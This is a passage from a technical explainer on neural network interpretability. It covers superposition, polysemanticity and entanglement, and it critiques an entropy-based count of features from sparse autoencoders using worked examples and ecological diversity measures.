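# Measuring Feature Entanglement and Polysemanticity with Sparse Autoencoders under Different Training Regularisation

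## What are polysemanticity, superposition and entanglement, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, one per neuron, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to study the inner workings of the first network, called the host network. They hope that each direction stands for a feature, meaning one property of the input that a person could name, such as "this text is in Korean".

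A second network is necessary because single neurons rarely match single features. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Engineers regularise networks by penalising large weights, switching neurons off at random or training on deliberately misleading inputs, mostly to improve the network's performance on data it has not seen. These methods are not meant to aid interpretability, but they might leave the features inside the network more tangled or less. Finding out which requires a clear definition of "tangled", which can mean at least three things.

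### Two neurons on a sheet of paper

Take a layer with only two neurons and draw it as a plane, with the activation of one neuron on the horizontal axis and the activation of the other on the vertical. A feature is an arrow from the origin. When feature $i$ has the value $f_i$, it pushes the layer's activation $f_i$ units along its arrow $w_i$, and when several features are present the pushes add up. (That features are straight arrows at all is an assumption. It holds for many known features but perhaps not all: some language models seem to lay out the days of the week in a circle.)

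*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a drawing to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes. The axes are two neurons, and two arrows represent features. When each arrow lies along its own axis, each neuron responds to exactly one feature. When both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The arrows are still at right angles, however, and rotating them back recovers the original picture with nothing lost.

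Three features can also be drawn in the same plane, as unit arrows 120 degrees apart. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles, so these three must overlap, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. If only the first feature is active, with value $t$, reading the activation along each arrow gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values, $t$, 0 and 0. If two features are active at $t$, the same readout gives $t/2$ for each of them. If all three are active at $t$, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

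A third drawing separates superposition from entanglement. Place two features in the plane at 60 degrees. There are only as many features as dimensions, so the layer has no surplus to squeeze in. But the arrows overlap, with inner product 1/2, and anyone who reads the first feature along its own arrow also picks up half the value of the second. Anyone who pushes the activation along the first arrow, to strengthen that feature, moves the reading of the second as well. Entanglement is this overlap between feature directions. For a readout direction $v_i$ and an activation $x$, Shi and colleagues write it as cross-talk:

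$$v_i \cdot x = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

For the 60-degree pair, a different choice of $v_i$ makes the second term zero, but for three features in a plane, no choice makes it zero for all three at once.

Polysemanticity is a property of a single unit, entanglement of a pair of directions, and superposition of a whole layer. Superposition implies the other two. With more features than neurons, at least one neuron must serve two features. Some directions must also overlap, because the squared inner products of $M$ arrows of length 1 in $N$ dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs of different arrows, total at least $M(M-N)/N$. The three arrows at 120 degrees reach exactly this minimum, which is 1.5. Neither polysemanticity nor entanglement implies superposition.

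The literature uses "superposition" more loosely than this. The formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires that every feature in the set overlap at least one other and that a single decoder recover all their values to a stated tolerance. The 60-degree pair meets that definition, so they define a separate number, recoverable features per dimension, for the claim that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. That last sense is the relevant one for most measurements made with SAEs.

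### The toy model of superposition

In a real network nobody knows the true features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built a network in which the experimenter makes them up. The input is a vector $f$ of $M$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this vector into $N$ dimensions, with $N$ smaller than $M$, and tries to rebuild it:

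$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the vector for feature $i$. The product $W^\top W$ holds the inner product of every pair of these vectors, so its off-diagonal entries measure the entanglement between each pair of different features in the layer. Training minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (f_i - f'_i)^2$, where the weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

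With 20 features of declining importance and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always stores the 5 most important features at right angles and drops the other 15. The ReLU version does the same when the inputs are dense. As the inputs become sparser, it stores additional features, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranges them in antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.

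The smallest case shows why sparsity matters so much. Shi and colleagues take two features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a layer with one dimension. One option is to give the dimension to the first feature and always guess zero for the second, which costs an expected squared error of $p$. The other is to store both as an antipodal pair, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$, and to read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This fails only when both are active and cancel. That happens with probability $p^2$ and costs an error on each, so the total is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.1$ the comparison is 0.02 against 0.1, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.0002 against 0.01. Sharing wins whenever $p$ is below one half. (The baseline is a bit of a pushover: if it guesses the dropped feature's average instead of zero, sharing wins only below one third.)

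Superposition depends on the nonlinear readout. The best linear decoder for the same pair explains half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the general model by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. When inputs are very sparse, nearly all the weight falls on inputs with at most one active feature. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative overlap without adding to the loss, and a slightly negative bias $b$ removes small positive overlaps too. The remaining loss comes from features occurring together, which is rare when features are sparse.

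The network therefore ignores each feature, stores it in shared dimensions or gives it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each outcome occurs for two features in one dimension by varying the sparsity and the relative importance of one feature. They trained ten models at each setting and found sharp boundaries between the outcomes. In larger models with equally important features, they found that the feature vectors formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though they suspect this result is partly an artefact of the toy model.

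Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same architecture on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow layers, some features were stored with arrows of ordinary length and the rest had arrows of almost no length, even though all the features were statistically identical. At every width they tried, the layer stored more features than it had dimensions. Beyond a critical width, it stored every feature. That width grows in proportion to the number of simultaneously active features, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the number of active features roughly halves the width needed. When some features occur more often than others, the frequent ones are more likely to be stored.

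These results come from a toy model trained only to copy its input, with independent features chosen in advance. A trained language model does much more than copy, and its features are correlated. The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition and which pressures lead to it, but how much superposition a given layer of a real model contains has to be measured.

### Features competing for dimensions

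Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these observations into a kind of budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. An arrow at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2. Each of the three arrows at 120 degrees has $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$, so together they have 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions, so once it reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses some.

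Training then allocates capacity where it lowers the loss most. The marginal benefit of capacity, meaning how much a little more of it would lower the loss, is the same for every feature that gets only part of a dimension. A feature whose marginal benefit is above this level even with a full dimension keeps the full dimension, and a feature whose marginal benefit is below it even at zero capacity gets none.

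Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network with squared activations that has to compute a weighted sum of squares. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the inputs, which is high when values are mostly near zero and occasionally large. If $k$ is 3 or less, sharing dimensions never helps, and each feature gets either a full dimension or none. If $k$ is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between $2\mu/(k-1)$ and $\mu$, where the total budget determines the threshold $\mu$. For a feature that is nonzero with probability $p$ and then uniform around zero, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$. Sparser inputs therefore entangle features over a wider range of importance, which starts at $\mu/4$ when $p = 0.2$ and at about $0.02\mu$ when $p = 0.02$.

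The exact threshold applies only to that model. The budget idea is more general, and it gives a reason to expect regularisation to matter, because a penalty or noise changes how much a model gains from giving a feature more capacity. But capacity does not depend on how features line up with neurons. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves every $C_i$ unchanged, so the 45-degree pair scores 1 and 1 even though both neurons are thoroughly mixed. Capacity therefore measures entanglement, despite the paper's title, and polysemanticity needs a separate measure.

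### What the sparse autoencoder does

An SAE runs the toy model in reverse. The toy model packs many features into a few dimensions; the SAE takes the few dimensions and tries to unpack them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector $x$ passes through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

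The encoder compares $x$ with each of its stored patterns, and the ReLU sets every weak match to zero. The surviving numbers in $z$ are the active latents. Each latent has a direction of its own, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' values. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

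The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the latents (the sum of their absolute values), which penalises any nonzero activation. Bricken and colleagues fix each dictionary column at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its columns to compensate.

If the best reconstruction needs a latent to have the value $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The L1 penalty therefore switches off weak latents, as intended, but also makes strong ones too small by $\lambda/2$, a bias known as shrinkage. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. A TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents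 on each input, setting the rest to zero.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of latents therefore doesn't estimate the number of features, so counting measures use how activation spreads over the latents instead. A latent is only a candidate feature, and showing that it matches something the host network represents requires separate evidence.

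### Mixed neurons, crowded layers, mixed latents

Papers on this subject report "less polysemanticity" or "more superposition" about three different objects. They respond to different changes.

| Object | Where it lives | Changes if the layer's axes rotate? | Changes with a different SAE on the same host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | One neuron of the host network | Yes | No |
| Superposition | A whole layer of the host network | No | No, though the estimate may |
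| Polysemantic latent | One unit of the SAE | No, since the dictionary can rotate along | Yes |

Removing superposition does not necessarily remove polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues trained host networks to have very sparse activations, in the extreme case with a single neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next word, and one neuron either fires or does not. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The result depends on cross-entropy, the loss that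 language models train on, and may not hold under squared error. Polysemantic neurons also occur in networks that are wider than they need to be.

The SAE itself can cause mixed latents. If it has fewer latents than the layer has features, it cannot give each feature its own latent, however cleanly the host represents those features. Clean latents are also little evidence that the host's neurons are clean, because SAEs can extract fairly clean latents from layers full of mixed neurons, which is why they are popular.

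### Regularising the host, regularising the autoencoder

Host regularisation covers anything added while the host network trains. Five kinds come up repeatedly:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss. It pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, so many weights end up at or very near zero. Some authors apply it to activations instead.
- An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights. Its pull is proportional to the weight, so large weights shrink a lot and small ones seldom reach zero.
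- Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Under plain gradient descent this is the same thing as an L2 penalty. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, the two differ: Adam rescales the L2 pull along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrink less, whereas the AdamW variant applies the decay directly to the weights.
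- Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them.
- Adversarial training alters each training input slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network to give the right answer regardless.

SAE regularisation is applied after the host has been trained and its weights are fixed. The researcher records the host's activations and trains the SAE on them, with the penalty $\lambda \|z\|_1$ or a limit of $K$ latents. "L1 regularisation" may therefore refer to the host's weights, the host's activations or the SAE's latents. An L1 penalty on the host can change the features it learns, whereas one on the SAE changes only the description of features that are already there.

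Even a careful experiment can confuse the effects of the host's regularisation with those of the SAE's sparsity penalty. Suppose a researcher trains one host with weight decay and one without, then fits SAEs with the same $\lambda$ to both, and the decay has halved the size of the activations. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, while the L1 term grows only in proportion to them. Halving the activations therefore divides the error by four and the penalty by two, so the same $\lambda$ acts twice as strongly on the decayed host. Its SAE will tend to show fewer active latents even if both hosts arrange their features in the same way. Rescaling the activations to a common size before fitting the SAEs removes this artefact.

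## How can the features in a layer be counted?

The features in a layer can be counted only if there is a definite number of them. There may not be, because a longer list of directions can often describe the same activations using fewer directions at a time, and a shorter list using more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the number is not arbitrary. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$, and that the inputs are varied enough. Then any list with even one direction fewer that still describes every activation exactly must use twice as many directions for some input.

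This is reassuring but does not help anyone find $M$, because an SAE reconstructs activations with some error and the researcher chooses the number of latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed way to get a count out of an SAE. Its count, called effective features or $F$, is easy to compute and gives sensible results in several small networks. However, $F$ is not an estimate of $M$, and the paper's interpretation of it is not quite right.

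### From activations to effective features

Take a trained host network and an SAE fitted to one of its layers. Run $S$ inputs through both and write $z_{i,s}$ for the activation of latent $i$ on input $s$. Add up each latent's activations over all the inputs, then divide by the grand total for all $D$ latents:

$$a_i = z_{i,1} + z_{i,2} + \dots + z_{i,S}, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_D}$$

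The share $p_i$ is latent $i$'s fraction of the total activation across all latents. A latent can have a large share because it fires often or because it fires strongly. One that fires on 1% of inputs with value 10 has the same share as one that fires on 10% of inputs with value 1.

The shares add up to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution, and Shannon's entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads. The remaining steps are

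$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The exponential turns the entropy back into a number of things. Four equal shares have an entropy of about 1.39 and eight equal shares about 2.08, which nobody would recognise as counts, whereas $F$ is 4 and 8. If one latent has all the activation, $F$ is 1. If all $D$ latents have equal shares, $F$ is $D$, and every other case falls in between.

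For example, suppose an SAE on a layer of two neurons has four latents, and their summed activations are 400, 200, 100 and 100. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Since these are all powers of one half, the entropy is

$$H = \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3\right)\ln 2 = 1.75 \ln 2$$

so $F = 2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$ and $\psi \approx 1.68$. Bereska and colleagues interpret this as two physical neurons doing the work of 3.36 "virtual neurons". On their reading, a layer with $\psi$ above 1 must have superposition, and a layer at or below 1 can do without it. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same filters at every position of an image, they treat each position as a separate input and take $N$ to be the number of channels.

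They use the SAE's L1 penalty to justify summing activations, rather than their squares or on-off counts. The penalty grows with every unit of activation, so training favours a higher activation only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Squaring would give too much weight to occasional large values, and on-off counts would ignore activation strength. Their appendix derives a formula in which a latent's activation is proportional to its contribution. That formula leaves out shrinkage, which subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the activation of every active latent when the dictionary columns have length 1. The subtraction removes a larger fraction of a weak latent's activation. If two latents contribute 1 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, their activations are 0.95 and 0.05, and the weaker one's share falls from 9% to 5%. The shares are therefore a rough guide to how much each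 latent contributes to the reconstruction, and they understate the contribution of weak latents.

They also depend on the lengths of the dictionary columns. Doubling a column and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the latent's share. Giving every column length 1 avoids this problem. Bereska and colleagues instead use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which limits the problem because a longer column then also raises the latent's activation.

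### Simpler ways to count

Counting every latent that ever fires would give a latent that fires once by accident the same weight as one that fires constantly. Adding a fifth latent with 0.1% of the activation to the example above raises the number of active latents from 4 to 5, but raises $F$ only from 3.36 to 3.39.

The raw count also grows with the size of the dictionary. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients for the single concept "Monster", with 32 latents active on each input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that fired at least once rose about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228. $F$ can also grow with the dictionary when the SAE's sparsity penalty is weak, but stray latents add very little to $F$.

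In a toy model, the experimenter can count from the weights and skip the SAE. A feature that the model stores has a column of length about 1 in the matrix $W$, and a feature that it ignores has a column of length about 0. The sum of the squared column lengths (the squared Frobenius norm of $W$) is therefore roughly the number of stored features. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\psi_{\mathrm{Frob}} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{N}$$

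For five unit-length columns in two neurons, the measure correctly gives 2.5 features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues used the inverse, dimensions per feature, for toy models with equally important features, and Bereska and colleagues adopted it as their baseline. The measure requires $W$, the matrix from true features to neurons, which no one has for a real network. It also changes with scale, because doubling every weight quadruples the count. Replacing $W$ with the SAE's dictionary doesn't help if every column has length 1, because the sum of squared lengths is then just the number of latents, which the researcher chose.

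A finer weight-based score, called dimensionality, gives each feature its own fraction of a dimension. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that this score can award a full dimension to a feature that the network has dropped. This does happen when the feature's arrow is tiny and at right angles to all the others, because such an arrow scores 1 however short it is. But the paper's own example depends on a formula that omits a normalisation. In that example, two features lie along the two neuron axes and a third lies at 45 degrees with an arrow about a millionth as long, and the paper gives the third a score of 1. The original dimensionality, which Shi and colleagues point out is identical to the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, gives it a score of $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

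### What ecologists count

Ecologists met this problem long before anyone trained an SAE. A forest may contain a thousand species, of which one makes up nine tenths of the trees, and calling it a thousand-species forest seems generous. They use a family of effective numbers, the Hill numbers, with a parameter $q$:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes an effective number as the number of types in an equally diverse collection where every type is equally common. The effective number of order 0 is the number of types present, which corresponds to counting active latents. It counts rare and common types equally, as *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) notes. The formula is undefined at order $q = 1$, but its limit there is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which is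 $F$. The effective number of order 2 is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Rare types affect the result less as the order increases, according to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020).

| Shares of the latents | Order 0 (number active) | Order 1 ($F$) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 and four of 0.025 | 5 | 1.59 | 1.23 |

The orders give the same count when the shares are equal but can give very different counts when they are not, so the choice of order 1 matters. The entropies behind all positive orders add up over independent distributions, change smoothly and are largest when all shares are equal, although Bereska and colleagues defend order 1 by saying that only Shannon entropy has these properties. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* gives a better argument, which is that only order 1 lets diversity be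 split into independent parts within and between groups. With SAEs, researchers could then separate the variety among families of related latents from the variety inside each family.

The participation ratio, which neuroscientists use to estimate how many dimensions a population of neurons occupies, is a Hill number as well. Its shares come from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the neurons' activations along their principal axes, and its order is 2:

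$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $n$. If one of the $n$ shrinks but stays above zero, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank. The order-1 version, effective rank, responds more to a long tail of small variances, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out.

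Neither version can detect superposition, because a layer of $N$ neurons has only $N$ principal axes and the count cannot exceed $N$. For example, three independent, equally active features at 120 degrees in a plane spread their variance evenly over two axes, so the participation ratio is 2. An SAE that finds all three directions gives $F = 3$. This limitation is the main reason for training an SAE first.

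One could also apply effective rank to the latents instead of the neurons. Bereska and colleagues tried something similar but abandoned it, reasoning that the matrix of latent co-activations has rank at most $N$. That limit holds for a linear encoder, but an encoder with a ReLU can exceed it. For example, suppose a single neuron stores two features as an antipodal pair and takes the values 1 and −1. The two latents then take the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their co-activation matrix has rank 2 although $N$ is 1. The SAE study *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the effective rank of the co-activation matrix to describe how diversely an SAE uses its latents.

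If an SAE splits one feature into two latents that always fire together with equal strength, $F$ counts two features, while the effective rank correctly counts one. However, the effective rank would also count two different features as one if they always occurred together. When the SAE splits a feature into latents that fire on different inputs, both measures count each latent separately.

### Toy models with a known answer

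Bereska and colleagues tested $F$ on 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The features declined in importance, with the last about a thousandth as important as the first, and input sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. For each trained model, they recorded 10,000 activations and fitted an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

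The entropy and Frobenius measures of superposition, when computed from the toy models' own weights, both tracked the visible overlap in $W^\top W$ with a correlation of 0.99. A second test used only the SAEs, without the toy models' weights. The entropy measure, computed from latent activations, correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. The Frobenius measure, computed from the SAEs' weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4, and its relationship to the reference values was not linear. The correlation for $F$ remained high across a range of SAE settings but fell at the extremes.

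The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that an SAE can be used in place of the true weights in this toy setting. It is weaker evidence that $F$ counts features, because a measure that always gave half the right number would have a correlation of 1. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get here, since the sweep over sparsity takes the models from almost no superposition to a great deal of it.

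The larger gap in the validation is that its inputs are so uniform. In any one of these toy models, all 20 features are equally frequent and take values from the same range. They differ in importance, which affects whether the model stores them, but not in how often or how strongly they occur. Features stored with arrows of similar length therefore have similar shares, and when shares are similar, every Hill number gives nearly the same answer. The validation barely tests layers with a few dominant features and many rare ones, where the choice of order matters. Real networks look like this. On the language model Pythia-70M, the same researchers found that feature shares follow a power law.

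### Sorting, reversing and adding

Toy models only copy their inputs, so Bereska and colleagues used Tracr to build networks that compute something. Tracr compiles a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They compiled two programs, one that reverses a sequence of up to five digits and one that sorts it. The reversal network had 45 dimensions. They compressed the networks with a learned projection followed by a ReLU, as in the toy model, and trained the projection to preserve the original outputs. They then fitted SAEs with 100 latents to the last layer. They also trained transformers of the same shape from scratch.

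$F$ was 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting in both the compiled and the trained networks. At 45 dimensions, the reversal network therefore had a $\psi$ of about 0.3. As the researchers removed dimensions, $\psi$ rose towards 1 and levelled off without passing it. When they compressed further, $F$ fell at the same rate as the number of dimensions until the network stopped working.

They attribute this to the tasks having no sparsity to exploit. Reversing a sequence needs roughly the same internal variables on every input, and the toy model stores nothing in superposition when its inputs are dense. This explanation fits, and the result shows that an SAE with plenty of spare latents does not automatically indicate superposition. But they had hoped to calibrate against a range of known superposition levels and got only one. They report the totals of 12 and 10 but not whether the latents match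 the variables in the program, so it remains open whether 12 is the right number. The best evidence for 12 is that performance suffered when the layer had fewer dimensions than that.

The other experiment follows a network through grokking, in which it first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network with 48 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 53. They trained it on 40% of all pairs and measured $F$ at 100 points over 25,000 training steps. $F$ fell sharply just as the network began to generalise. They suggest that a memorising network needs many features, in effect a lookup table, and can drop most of them once it has found the rule.

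They compared $F$ with the local learning coefficient, which measures model complexity by how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the trained solution. The two had a correlation of 0.908 across 100 measurements, all from a single run with one random seed. Two quantities that both decline during training will correlate strongly whether or not they are linked, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so the reported significance ($p < 0.001$) means little. The timing of the sudden drop in $F$ is more interesting, because the learning coefficient declined smoothly. But if the activations shrank at the same moment, a fixed L1 penalty would suppress more latents, which could account for part of the drop.

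### Is F the number of neurons a layer needs?

Bereska and colleagues define the diversity index $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the observed features without interference, and they derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem. If they are right, $\psi = 1$ is a natural boundary, and superposition occurs on only one side of it.

The theorem bounds the length of messages and does not involve neurons. Suppose a source repeatedly emits one of four symbols, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The binary code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses an average of 1.75 digits per symbol, and the theorem implies that no lossless binary code can have a lower average. In a long message of $n$ symbols, only about $F^n$ sequences are at all likely, where $F = 2^{1.75}$, so the source resembles one with $F$ equally likely symbols. $F$ is the effective size of the alphabet, a phrase that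 Bereska and colleagues use when they discuss limitations.

There are two natural ways to bring neurons in, and $F$ is the answer to neither. If the aim is only to tell messages apart, one neuron can go a long way. With values between $-R$ and $R$ and a resolution of $\delta$, $m$ neurons can distinguish up to $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ states, according to Shi and colleagues. A single neuron between −1 and 1 with a resolution of 0.01 has 201 states, far more than four symbols require. If the aim is instead to give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, then four features need four dimensions, no matter how unequal their shares are. The 3.36 from the worked example is the right number of neurons for neither purpose. (Shares are not symbol probabilities in any case, because several latents can be active on the same input.)

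A small example shows how far this can go wrong. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents five features as unit-length arrows in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and on each input exactly one feature has the value 1 while the rest are 0. Neighbouring arrows have an inner product of 0.31, and arrows further apart have a negative one. A decoder can recover all five features perfectly by taking the inner product of the activation with each arrow, subtracting 0.31, replacing negative results with zero and rescaling. The layer therefore has 2.5 recoverable features per neuron, so its features are in superposition.

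Suppose an SAE has found all five directions. If the five features are equally common, $F$ is 5 and $\psi$ is 2.5, as they should be. If one of them occurs on 90% of inputs and the other four on 2.5% each, $F$ is about 1.59 and $\psi$ is about 0.80. By the proposed criterion, the layer now has spare capacity, even though only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights, the arrows, the dictionary and the decoder's accuracy are the same.

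So a $\psi$ below 1 does not rule out superposition. This is also true for the sorting and reversal networks, where the evidence against superposition comes more from the loss of performance under compression than from $\psi$.

$F$ can fall when a layer gains a feature, although Bereska and colleagues list the opposite as a property of their measure. Four equally active features in two neurons give $F = 4$ and $\psi = 2$. If a fifth feature is added with nine times the combined activation of the other four, its share is 0.9 and each of the others has a share of 0.025, so $\psi$ drops from 2 to 0.80.

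The number of neurons a layer needs to store its features depends on how many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked this out for $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active on any input. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If one fixed linear map has to read every feature to within a set error, about $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough, and at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed with an unrestricted decoder and nearly quadruples it with a linear one. For features that are either present or absent, the lower bound for linear maps still holds when the readout has a bias and a nonlinear activation, as an SAE's encoder does.

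These results do not involve the entropy of the shares, and $F$ contains no information about $k$. Four equally active latents give $F = 4$ whether they fire one at a time or always together.

### Angles between directions

$F$ also does not depend on the angles between feature directions. Two equally active features at right angles in a plane give $F = 2$ and $\psi = 1$. If the angle between them falls to 60 degrees, their entanglement rises from 0 to 0.5, but an SAE that finds both directions still gives the same $F$ and $\psi$.

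Ecologists also recognise this weakness in Hill numbers, which treat all species as completely different from each other. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) notes this in arguing for measures that include similarity, and cites a requirement that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged. $F$ fails this requirement whenever an SAE has learned the same direction twice, because it counts the two copies as two features.

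It seems better to count features with $F$ and measure overlap separately. Weighting the inner products between directions by the latents' shares and taking the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues would merge duplicates, but it would also merge distinct features in superposition. For example, three equally active directions 120 degrees apart in a plane give a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues, so the count is 2 instead of 3. Like the participation ratio, any count built this way cannot exceed $N$.

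### Reading F comparatively

Bereska and colleagues advise against reading $F$ as a literal count of features. An SAE may split one feature into several latents, merge several into one, miss some altogether or learn latents that correspond to nothing in the host network. The count also changes with the SAE's settings. They recommend comparing networks whose SAEs have the same architecture, dictionary size and L1 coefficient, and using inputs that match the network's operating conditions.

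This advice is sensible and corrects for errors that affect both networks alike, but it does not correct for unequal shares. If a regulariser makes one of a host network's four equally active features ten times as active and leaves the other three unchanged, $F$ falls from 4 to about 2.2, although the network still has all four features. The SAE can also produce unequal shares by itself if it relies on some latents more than others. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on whole chunks of text, computes the same entropy-based count over a sample of latents, but divides it by the number of live latents in the sample and uses the result to describe how well the SAE uses its dictionary.

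A drop in $F$ between two networks therefore has at least two explanations, fewer features or activation spread less evenly among them. Reporting a second Hill number can help distinguish the two. If the number of latents above some small share also falls, features have probably disappeared. If that number holds steady, activation has become more concentrated in a few latents.

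## How is overlap between features, or mixing within one unit, measured?

Measuring overlap between features or mixing within one unit requires something other than the count $F$, which does not change when two feature directions move closer together and does not show whether a particular neuron or latent responds to one thing or several. Researchers use measures based on the angles between directions, how directions line up with known concepts or with neurons, or the values a unit takes on different inputs. Most are easy to compute but also easy to misread, often because nobody has worked out what score a random arrangement would get.

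### Angles between dictionary directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For an SAE with $D$ latents and decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$, the mean absolute cosine is

$$\frac{1}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

A lower value means less overlap on average. Three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane score 0.5.

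That sounds like a lot of overlap, but arrows drawn at random in a plane do worse, with an expected score of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. For random directions in $N$ dimensions, the expected score is

$$\frac{\Gamma(N/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((N+1)/2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

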